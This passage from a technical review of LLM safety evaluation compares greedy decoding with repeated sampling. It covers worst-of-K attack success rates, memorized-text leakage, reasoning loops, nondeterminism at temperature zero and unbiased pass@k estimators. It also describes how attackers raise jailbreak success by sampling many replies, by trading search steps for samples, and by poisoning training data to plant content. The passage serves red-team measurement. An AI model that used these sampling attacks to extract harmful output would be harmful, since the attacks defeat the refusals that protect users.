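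Llama 3.1 8B appears in both experiments, and its results show how much the gap depends on the test. On plain requests, its failure rate rose from 1.6% to 74.0%, a factor of 46, with 10,000 samples. On the altered prompts, it started at 37%, so it could only about double. A claim such as "greedy testing understates risk 46 times" therefore applies only to one model, one set of prompts and one number of samples.

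The last row of the table shows the model that Qi and colleagues trained to refuse even after a harmful opening, which did well in their own tests. Here it looks very safe on one reply but fails on about half of the requests within 50 replies. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training covered only one kind of harmful opening, taken from a version of the same model fine-tuned to be harmful, and that other openings still get through. This training is probably still worth having, but a test with one reply per prompt would greatly exaggerate its benefit against an attacker.

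The gap can be small. For the model defended with circuit breakers, which act on its internal representations, the success rate rose by only nine points over 50 replies. A greedy test would have been a fairly good guide for this model, though a tester couldn't have known that without sampling.

Beyer and colleagues also report that the ranking of models changes with the number of replies sampled. Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B on one reply (20% against 37%) but less safe on 50 (87% against 79%). They attribute this to Gemma's rare but severely harmful replies.

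The evidence for a full reversal is weaker than the evidence for a narrowing gap. A difference of eight requests out of 100 could be chance. When Beyer and colleagues ran the search with a different objective, Gemma scored 6% and Llama 29% on one reply. On 50 replies, Gemma scored 79% and Llama 84%. Gemma's apparent advantage shrank from 23 points to 5 but didn't reverse. In both cases Gemma gained more from repetition than Llama did, so the explanation about rare replies fits the data even if the final order is uncertain.

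Fifty tries take more computation than one, which could explain why they succeed more often. Beyer and colleagues therefore compared attacks using the same total computation. One step of the search takes as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 replies, depending on the method, so an attacker can give up a few steps and sample many replies instead. With total computation held fixed, adding sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. The prompts clearly improved as the search went on in only one of the five methods, with a smaller improvement in a second. Much of the success that earlier papers credited to clever prompts may therefore have come from trying repeatedly.

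Most replies fall into three fairly distinct groups on the judge's scale from 0 to 1: refusals (below 0.1), compliant answers that are incomplete or irrelevant (0.3 to 0.5), and answers that are both compliant and harmful (above 0.5). The groups stayed in the same score ranges throughout the search. The search made refusals less common, but compliant answers were about as likely to be harmful at the end as at the beginning.

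Because the scores fall into widely separated groups, a single sampled reply can be a usable harmful answer even when the greedy reply is a complete refusal. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would overstate the harm, because it would include the middle group. Beyer and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 excludes most of that group, and Angell and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 is stricter.

### Does the same thing happen outside refusals?

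Scholten and colleagues and Reisizadeh and colleagues showed that greedy tests of unlearning also miss much of what sampling finds. For training data leakage, however, greedy decoding finds more than sampling does on the first try. In *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Tiwari and Suh (2024) gave two older models, Llama and OPT, the first 50 tokens of passages from their training data and measured how likely each model was to continue with the original text. They used five sets of 10,000 to 15,000 passages. In some sets the continuation was a four-token name, such as that of a person or an organisation, and in others it was 50 tokens long.

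They didn't need to sample or to use a judge. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which anybody with access to the model can calculate:

$$P(\text{original continuation}) = \prod_{n=1}^{m} P(t_n \mid \text{prefix}, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Here m is the length of the continuation and $t_n$ is its nth token. Judge errors complicate the results on refusals but can't affect this measurement.

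A small example shows why greedy decoding reproduces more memorized text than a single sample does. Suppose a model gives each of the next 50 tokens of a memorized passage a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage on the first try. A single sample has to draw the right token 50 times in a row, which has probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose that in a second passage one of the 50 tokens has probability 0.3 and ranks second, while the others still have probability 0.95. Greedy decoding will never reproduce this passage, but each sample has about a 2.4% chance of doing so. Fifty samples have a 71% chance of reproducing it at least once, and a 98% chance of reproducing the first passage.

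Tiwari and Suh found that random decoding overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 samples, depending on the decoding method and the set of passages. With one exception, it took no more than about 20. The standard measure allows one try per passage. It understated leakage by a factor of up to 2.14 for somebody who can prompt the model 30 times per passage. Earlier researchers had relied on that measure when they concluded that greedy decoding was the best way to test for leakage, and a common definition of memorization requires the greedy output to match.

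The crossover points are approximate because Tiwari and Suh count a passage as leaked after X tries if its probability is above 1/X. For the values of X in question, a passage exactly at that threshold has only a 63% to 70% chance of appearing in X tries. Some passages below the threshold would also appear, so the errors partly cancel.

Their results also resemble the earlier findings about refusals in that the start is the main obstacle. Later tokens in a passage were up to ten times easier to extract than earlier ones. A wrong token early on usually leads the model away from the original text. For 85% to 95% of the names, allowing one or two wrong tokens didn't make extraction any more likely under top-k sampling.

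The factor of 2.14 is small next to the factors of 27 or 46 for refusals, partly because 30 tries are far fewer than 10,000. Developers also train models specifically to make a refusal the most likely response, which keeps the greedy failure rate close to zero. Ordinary models get no comparable training to keep memorized text from being the most likely output, so greedy decoding already finds much of it.

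### Do larger models and reasoning models have the same gap?

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models. The models in *The Instability of Safety* have 7 to 12 billion parameters, those that Beyer and colleagues tested have fewer than 10 billion, and four of Angell and colleagues' five have 8 billion or fewer. One reason is the amount of computation that repeated sampling requires. Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests means judging more than three million replies per model, so Angell and colleagues also developed a way to estimate small failure probabilities from fewer samples. They left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations because of the computation required.

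Model size alone is a poor basis for predicting how larger models would behave. The smallest model that Angell and colleagues tested did worst, but three others with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 17.9% to 74.0%. In the leakage results, larger models leaked more training text on average, yet about 31% of passages were easier to extract from a smaller model. A larger model might refuse more reliably and still leak more memorized text.

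*Position* says that sampling many replies to the same prompt at temperature 1 can often break frontier models. It bases this on an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, in which more samples consistently meant more successes. This is some evidence that repetition matters for larger models too, but *Position* gives no failure rates and no greedy comparison, so we can't tell from it how large the gap is.

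Joshi and colleagues do give figures for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Its attack success rate is 3% with greedy decoding and 28% with eight samples. They also report that greedy decoding misses a larger share of the risk in more capable models. If this is true, greedy tests would be least reliable for the most capable models, where reliable tests matter most.

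There are good reasons not to rely on these results. The table's caption says they come from "our simulations", so it is unclear whether anybody ran these models and judged their replies. The paper also contradicts itself about DeepSeek-R1-Distill, grouping it with models whose risk is high under both greedy decoding and repeated sampling but elsewhere describing its greedy risk as almost zero for at least 75% of prompts. Reasoning models still need to be measured directly.

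Outside testers can't make that measurement on closed models that don't allow greedy decoding. They can still compare one sampled reply with many. This would show how much risk repeated sampling adds, but not how much a greedy test would have understated that risk.

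## Which failures does greedy decoding show better than sampling?

Some failures, including memorized text and repetition loops, appear more often in greedy replies than in sampled ones. Greedy decoding reproduces more memorized text on the first try. In a repetition loop, the model repeats the same words, often until it reaches its length limit.

### Repetition loops

A model predicts each token from all the text so far, so each time it repeats a sentence, another repeat becomes more likely. This effect is stronger for sentences that have a high probability to begin with, according to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), and greedy decoding favours those sentences. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) with bringing wide attention to the problem.

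Suppose the chance that a model repeats a sentence is 0.6 after its first appearance, 0.8 after the second, 0.9 after the third and 0.95 from then on. Repeating is always the most probable choice, so greedy decoding never stops. Sampling can leave the loop at each round, and has a 59% chance of leaving within four rounds and an 85% chance within 24. Sampling therefore breaks many loops, but if the probability of repeating climbed to 0.999 instead, a sampled reply could also stay in the loop for hundreds of rounds.

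Loops had become less severe in ordinary chat models, but they returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. Pipis and colleagues gave several open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and collected 20 replies per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a reply as looping if the same sequence of roughly 30 words appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its replies, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%. Every model tested looped less as the temperature rose.

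The small models seem to loop because they haven't fully learned what to do next. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's replies, looped 30% of the time under greedy decoding, while the larger model looped 4% of the time. The smaller model also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Pipis and colleagues explain this with a calculation like the earlier one about refusals and compliant openings. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating is then the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding restates every time, even though the student's total probability of moving forward is still 0.7.

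Sampling gets such a model out of its loop but doesn't teach it the correct step. In an artificial path-finding task built on this idea, a small model at T = 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. They also report that most developers advise users to run reasoning models at a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

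*Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that, at least on arithmetic and recursive problems, models that fall into a loop start repeating ideas before they repeat wording. A tester who searches only for repeated text will therefore notice the loop late.

A greedy test reveals loops that a test at T = 1 would mostly miss, which is useful if the product will run at a low temperature. But a reasoning model that loops on a harmful request never reaches an answer, and a judge would probably mark the unfinished reply as harmless. None of these experiments used harmful requests, so we don't know how often this happens. Testers can avoid this error by counting unfinished replies separately from refusals.

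### Incoherence at high temperature

High temperatures cause the opposite problem, which a greedy test does not reveal. Sampling picks unsuitable tokens more often, and a few of them can derail a reply. Suppose the best next token has probability 0.99 and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At T = 1, sampling picks an unsuitable token one time in a hundred. At T = 1.5, it does so about half the time, because each unsuitable token becomes about a hundred times more likely relative to the best one.

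Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at temperatures up to 1.5. At 1.5, the model struggled to solve school mathematics problems and write working programs, but it still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

*The Instability of Safety* suggests that incoherent replies explain its low compliance at T = 1.0. Song and colleagues' figures support that explanation for some kinds of request. At T = 1.0, and without truncation in either experiment, Llama-3-8B's score on a programming benchmark fell from 58.5 under greedy decoding to 31.8. Its score on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests, rose from 26.8 to 29.2. Incoherence is therefore a plausible reason for fewer usable replies to a request for attack code, but a weaker one for a request for a phishing email.

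### Why one random draw can look milder

If a model's most probable reply is harmful, greedy decoding will show it every time, while a single random sample may miss it. If 70% of sampled replies are harmful, one sample misses the harm 30% of the time.

Responses to such prompts seem to be among the least consistent. Within each model in *The Instability of Safety*, verdicts were less consistent for requests that received more compliance. One request for harmful instructions got eight fully compliant replies, nine partial ones and three refusals over 20 tries at mixed temperatures. A single reply drawn from those 20 would fall short of full compliance 60% of the time.

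Over a whole test set, these misses can cancel out the extra failures that sampling finds on other prompts. This is why the greedy and single-sample rates in the invented five-prompt test set were close, at 20% and 17%.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7 for three models and 16 versions of an attack, and found averages even closer than these. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into a model's training data. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, so that a model asked for a poem would include a chosen year, animal, place or name.

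The planted content appeared in 38.4% of greedy replies and 38.9% of sampled ones. For a given model and version of the attack, the two rates differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points. The rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.991.

This is good evidence that a greedy test can replace a single-sample test for planted content. It is weaker evidence about refusals, because no safety training suppressed the planted words. Sun and colleagues also did not report how often the content appeared at least once in several tries, which is the measure that shows the large gaps in refusal tests.

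Average scores can also change with the decoding method. Song and colleagues compared one greedy run with the mean of 16 to 128 sampled runs at T = 1.0 on general benchmarks. Here are the scores for three of their models, with the greedy score first and the sampled mean second.

| Benchmark | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 82.6 / 82.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
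| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 49.6 / 50.1 | 26.8 / 29.2 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 83.5 / 72.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 / 84.1 | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.7 / 48.2 |

Greedy decoding and sampling give similar scores when there are few possible answers or the requests are easy. They differ most in programming, where one wrong token can break a program. Models mostly rank the same under both methods, though less reliably in mathematics and programming. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical questions, Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher than Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 against 23.5) but lower under sampling (16.1 against 18.4).

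These results suggest that, when a tester generates only one response, greedy decoding will often be better than sampling for judging whether a model can give competent help with a harmful task. For example, a model that can write working attack code may fail in a single draw at T = 1 because of a stray token, which makes it look less capable than it is.

### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

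The benefits of greedy decoding depend partly on getting the same reply each time, which the rounding errors described earlier can prevent. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right gives 1.00, because rounding removes each small number. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then a total of 1.01.

Changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, are the most common source of this noise, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The noise changes a greedy token only when it exceeds the gap between the two most probable tokens, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that noise has a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant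 effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise should therefore not change a refusal with probability 0.99, but it may change one with probability 0.45.

Noise depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured 8 times as much noise in bfloat16, a compact format common in AI, as in float16, which keeps three more binary digits. Float16 had 8,192 times as much noise as the more precise float32. When they trained models to widen the gap between the top tokens, the divergence rate for GSM8K answers fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

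Most changes in a response's wording don't change its safety verdict. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompts at T = 0 in batches of different sizes on three small models. Automatic scoring found changed verdicts in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals reworded as different refusals. Only one person judged the changes, so the corrected figure is approximate.

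The rate also depends on the model, ranging from 0% to 2.39% under automatic scoring in a larger comparison of 15 models. Replies changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, so the noise didn't consistently make replies more harmful.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect cases with the server's usual software and saw 22 verdicts change. With software that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size, no verdicts changed and every reply matched word for word. Joshi and colleagues note that such fixes have drawbacks, and other work describes a loss of speed.

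These rates are far below the 5% to 12% of requests that flipped at T = 0 in *The Instability of Safety*. That experiment compared five replies under three labels, which would by itself find more changes, and its judge sometimes labelled identical replies differently. If the judge was as inconsistent on all 876 requests as on those with identical replies, its inconsistency could account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5 7B's 81 flips, but only one or two of Llama 3.1 8B's approximately 45.

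This estimate is rough, because requests with identical replies may be easier or harder to label than others, but it shows that a flip rate at T = 0 can reflect inconsistency in the judge as much as in the model. To separate the two, a tester can save the replies and have the judge label each one several times.

### When a greedy test is the right one

A greedy test suits a product that itself runs at temperature 0, such as a tool that pulls names and dates out of documents. Sampled tests would measure behaviour that its users never see. Kadadekar recommends testing with the same batch setting and software as the real service, since either can change a verdict. The tester should also vary the wording of each request, because users will, and repeating one prompt at temperature 0 reveals little.

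Greedy decoding also works well for regression checks, in which developers change one part of a system and look for unwanted effects. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether safety verdicts change under speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The study compared 2,859 pairs of replies, each with one reply generated using speculative decoding and one without. The two replies were identical in 90.7% of pairs. The other 267 pairs differed in wording, and only ten of those differed in their safety verdict. With ordinary sampling, many pairs would have differed by chance, and ten changed verdicts would have been hard to notice.

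Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful replies. All 4,006 replies produced with it matched those produced with the normal draft model, as expected when the main model checks every token strictly. He makes no claim about higher temperatures or other software. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* reports refusals turning into compliance under attack, so passing a test on plain requests doesn't show how a model will respond to adversarial ones.

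A greedy regression check can also miss a change in probabilities that leaves the top token in place, as apparently happened with Booster. Developers who can see the model's probabilities can record the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities during the same run, which would reveal such a change without generating extra replies.

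## What exactly does a worst-of-K score measure?

A prompt fails a worst-of-K test if at least one of its K completions is harmful. If its failure probability is p, each completion is harmless with probability 1 − p, and K independent completions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one is harmful is therefore

$$F_K(p) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If a prompt has probability p of failing on a single draw, its chance of failing at least once in K draws is close to K times p when that product is well below 1. For example, a prompt with p = 0.001 has a 1.0% chance of failing within 10 draws. The chance rises to about 63% at K = 1/p and 95% at about K = 3/p.

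Angell and colleagues use the shortcut where it no longer works. They consider a service with a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. They correctly say that this service would produce one harmful reply a day on average, but they use this average in their formula as the chance of at least one. That chance is 63%, because some days would have several harmful replies and 37% of days would have none.

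### What the formula assumes

The formula requires independent draws that all have the same p. The tester therefore has to keep the prompt, model, decoding settings and judge fixed, and start each draw in a new conversation. Asking again in the same conversation doesn't produce an independent draw, because the model's earlier refusal is part of its input.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same assumption for AI agents, which act through software tools. They fix the agent's configuration and treat attempts at a task as independent, given that task's probability of success. But agents can change things outside the conversation, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones. If an agent deletes a file on its first attempt, the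 tester has to restore it before the second.

When p differs from draw to draw, as it would if a tester spread the K draws over several temperatures, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K} (1-p_j)$$

An attacker can also vary the wording of a request at random. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define an attempt as a fresh adversarial prompt, a fresh reply and a fresh verdict from the judge. The simple formula still works, but p now describes a request, averaged over the wordings the attacker might use, rather than one exact prompt. The formula fails if the attacker uses each refusal to improve the next prompt.

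*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a different mistake in tests of programming ability, that of counting the test cases run on one program as if they were separately generated programs. The equivalent mistake in a safety test would be to have ten judges grade one completion and report the result as worst-of-10.

### Why the average failure probability isn't enough

The score for a test set of N prompts is the average of the formula over the prompts:

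$$\mathrm{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

Averaging the p values before applying the formula gives a different answer. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, 90 might almost never fail, eight might fail one time in a hundred, and two might fail more than half the time.

| Prompts | Failure probability p | Expected to fail in 1 draw | Expected to fail within 25 draws | Expected to fail within 1,000 draws |
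|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.22 | 8.57 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.78 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| All 100 | 0.013 on average | 1.3 (1.3%) | 4.0 (4.0%) | 18.6 (18.6%) |

If every prompt had the average p of 0.013, worst-of-25 would be 27.7% and worst-of-1,000 would be almost exactly 100%. The true scores are much lower because a prompt can count as a failure only once. The two worst prompts produce most of the harmful completions, but only the first one from each adds to the score.

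A greedy test would show 2% if it failed only those two prompts, slightly more than the single-sample rate of 1.3%.

The single-sample rate is a poor guide to the score at larger K. With 100 prompts and an average p of 0.013, worst-of-25 could be anything from 2.0%, if nearly all the risk were in two prompts, to 27.7%, if every prompt carried the same risk. A defence can also improve one figure without changing the other. If further training halves p from 0.6 to 0.3 on the two worst prompts, the single-sample rate falls by almost half, from 1.3% to 0.7%, but worst-of-25 stays at 4.0%, because both prompts will still almost certainly fail within 25 samples.

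Milletarì and Kundu found this pattern in a test of ability. They compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. They found no statistically significant difference in the share of tasks solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

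In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Given a 28.8% success rate, the formula predicts that 100 samples would solve practically every problem. Even if the two results used different temperatures, that prediction is far off, because the problems vary so much in difficulty. Three of them had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first two are almost certain to yield a correct program within 100 tries, while the third has only a 39% chance.

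By the same arithmetic, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as K grows. Feng and colleagues tried two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was less successful on a single attempt was more successful by 15 attempts. This can happen when one method works nearly every time on a few requests and the other works occasionally on many. To predict the score at a large K, we therefore need to know how p is spread across prompts, as well as its average.

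### Estimating the score from samples

Testers don't know p, so they must estimate the score from completions. The simplest method is to draw one batch of K completions per prompt and record whether any is harmful. This is right on average, but it gives only one yes or no per prompt. In the 100-prompt example, the worst-of-25 score would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.3 points. Two careful testers could easily report 3% and 5% for the same model.

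The Codex paper gives a better method, which researchers now use widely. The tester draws n completions per prompt, where n is at least K, counts the c harmful ones and calculates

$$\widehat{F}_K = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{K}$ is the number of ways to choose K completions out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{K}$ is the number of ways to choose K harmless ones. The estimate is the share of possible batches of K that contain at least one harmful completion. Any given batch is entirely harmless with probability (1 − p)^K, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test.

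With 200 completions per prompt, the standard error in the example falls from 1.3 points to 0.4. Most of that improvement comes from drawing eight times as many completions, and averaging eight separate batches of 25 would do almost as well. Reusing completions in overlapping batches helps more when failures are common. For a single prompt with p = 0.1, it gives a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.1 for eight separate batches. The same 200 completions also give a score for every K up to 200, so testers who drew different numbers of completions can compare their results at the same K.

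Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed failure rate, c/n, into the original formula consistently gives too low a result, and that some of the error remains even when n is more than five times K. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the true chance of failure within 25 draws is 22.2%, but this method gives 14.8% on average from 25 completions and 21.1% from 200. In a safety test, the error makes a model look safer than it is, and more so when the tester draws fewer completions.

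Joshi and colleagues give an example in which 3 of 16 completions to one prompt are harmful. For K = 5, the unbiased method gives a 70.5% chance of at least one harmful completion, and the shortcut gives 64.6%. For K = 16, the value they are interested in, they report a chance above 95% in one place and exactly 1 in another. The first figure comes from the shortcut, and the second is what the unbiased method always gives when n equals K and at least one completion is harmful, because the only possible batch is the full sample. Neither figure shows that failure is nearly certain. A prompt with p = 0.08 has a 74% chance of failing at least once in 16 draws, and it would still fail three or more times about 13% of the time. They also seem to count the greedy reply among the 16, although it isn't a draw at the same settings.

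If none of the n completions is harmful, the unbiased method gives 0 for every K, and the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn that the true probability may still be above 0. For a prompt with p = 0.01, 200 draws will include no harmful completions 13% of the time.

More completions also can't make up for too few prompts if the tester wants to generalize to other requests. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 points when they treated the tasks as the independent units, but only 2.5 when they wrongly treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. If the prompts in the 100-prompt example are a random sample from a larger set of requests, the worst-of-25 estimate for that set would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even if we knew every p exactly.

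### What if harm comes in degrees?

When a judge scores completions from 0 to 1, a tester can record the highest of the K scores for each prompt, as Beyer and colleagues do, and average these maximums over the prompts. This average estimates the expected maximum severity among K completions.

It is closely related to the yes-or-no score. On the five-step scale that Angell and colleagues used (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the expected maximum for one prompt is

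$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \le K} h(r_j)\right] = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\left[1-(1-p_s)^K\right]$$

where $h(r_j)$ is the score of the jth completion, s takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and $p_s$ is the chance that one completion scores at least s. In other words, it is the average of four worst-of-K scores, each with a different threshold for harm.

Suppose a prompt produces a refusal (scored 0) 90% of the time, a half-useful answer (0.5) 9% of the time and a fully harmful answer (1) 1% of the time. One completion scores 0.055 on average, while the expected maximum over 25 completions is 0.58. A prompt that produces a fully harmful answer 3.4% of the time and otherwise refuses has the same expected maximum, but its chance of giving a fully harmful answer within 25 draws is 58%, compared with 22% for the first prompt. A tester should therefore report the share of prompts whose highest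 score passes a stated threshold as well as the expected maximum.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) reported two worst-of-K measures well before such tests became common for chat models. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. Five language models each generated 25 completions of up to 20 tokens per prompt. Perspective API, an automated detector, gave every completion a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more.

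For GPT-3 on non-toxic prompts, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.52 and the toxicity probability was 50%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 87%. The 50% could come from a single-sample rate of only 2.7% if all the prompts carried the same risk, or from a rate of 50% if half of them always produced toxic text and the rest never did. It therefore doesn't imply that half of GPT-3's completions were toxic.

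Perspective's scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A maximum of 0.9 might come from a mildly rude remark that the detector classified with high confidence. Later researchers have kept the 25 completions but sometimes changed the scorer. *Whispering Experts* (2024) uses a separate classifier because Perspective's provider can change the underlying model without notice.

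Both results rise with K, as *Aya Model* (2024) notes in its own toxicity tests. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 no prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 completions and 0.65 over 100. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) calls the measure "the highest possible toxicity score", which is misleading because more completions would push it higher.

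This dependence on K may have affected one of Gehman and colleagues' comparisons. They tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, and PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, at 17%. The next best method, further training on non-toxic text, had 23%. But they drew only ten completions per prompt for PPLM, because each took 14 seconds. If its 17% is based on those ten, the figure for 25 completions could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, so we can't tell which method was better.

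### Best-of-K, worst-of-K, pass@k and pass^k

Several names describe the same calculation, and "worst-of-K" has two meanings.

| Name | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-K in safety tests, ASR@K, best-of-K for an attacker | At least one of K completions is harmful | Can somebody get harm out of the model by trying repeatedly? |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is correct | Can the model solve the task if it gets several tries? |
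| pass^k | All k attempts are correct | Can users rely on the model every time? |
| Worst-of-K in accuracy tests | All K answers are correct | Is even the worst answer good enough? |

The worst of K completions for a safety evaluator is the best one for an attacker, who wants a harmful completion. If we count harm as success, ASR@K and pass@k are the same quantity. In accuracy work, the worst of K answers is correct only if all of them are, so worst-of-K matches pass^k. OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench applies worst-of-K to graded answers.

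*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, for customer-service agents, which have to get the same kind of request right for every customer. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability q, all k succeed with probability q^k. The unbiased estimate from n attempts with c successes is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

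Averages are misleading here too, but in the other direction. If GPT-4o had a 0.61 chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would be about 2%. The real figure is much higher because it succeeded at some tasks almost every time. Estimating pass^k by raising each task's observed success rate to the power k makes results look too good, as the same shortcut does in safety tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gives agents 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, includes both this shortcut and the unbiased formula. For a task with 10 successes in 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass^5 of 3.1%, while the unbiased estimate is 1.6%.

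The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows how much results vary between attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports both for three attempts at each data-analysis task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3, so for each task it either succeeded on all three attempts or failed on all three.

A safety score can also be written as pass^k, with a harmless completion counted as a success. In the 100-prompt example, the worst-of-25 score of 4.0% is equivalent to a pass^25 of 96.0%. Reading that 96.0% as pass@25 would be a serious mistake, because pass@25 requires only one harmless completion out of 25, and every prompt in the example would almost certainly meet that standard.

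"Best-of-K" also assumes that somebody can identify the best attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the sample. With 100 samples per problem, a version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. When they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, only 44.5% of the chosen programs were correct, compared with 37.7% for a single sample. ASR@K similarly assumes that the attacker can identify the best attempt. An attacker can easily recognize a usable phishing email, but may not be able to tell which of 1,000 sets of technical instructions would work.

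## How should K, the temperature and the prompts be chosen?

A test that estimates how often a product gives harmful replies needs a different design from one meant to find harmful replies to train against. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore advises evaluators to write down their objective first. Its guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, but this advice applies to them too.

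### How many samples catch a failure of a given size?

K depends on the rarest failure that the test has to catch. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful completion, the chance that all K draws are harmless, (1 − p)^K, has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$K \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 1% the result is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 samples.

| Failure probability p | K for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | K for 95% | K for 99% |
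|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more samples, but each tenfold drop in the failure probability p takes ten times as many.

These figures are for a single prompt. If a test set contains 20 prompts with p = 1%, a tester who draws 299 samples for each will miss one of them on average. A 95% chance of catching all 20 requires 594 samples per prompt, while a 95% chance of catching at least one requires only 15.

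### What does a clean result rule out?

The same formula also gives the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with n harmless completions in a row:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

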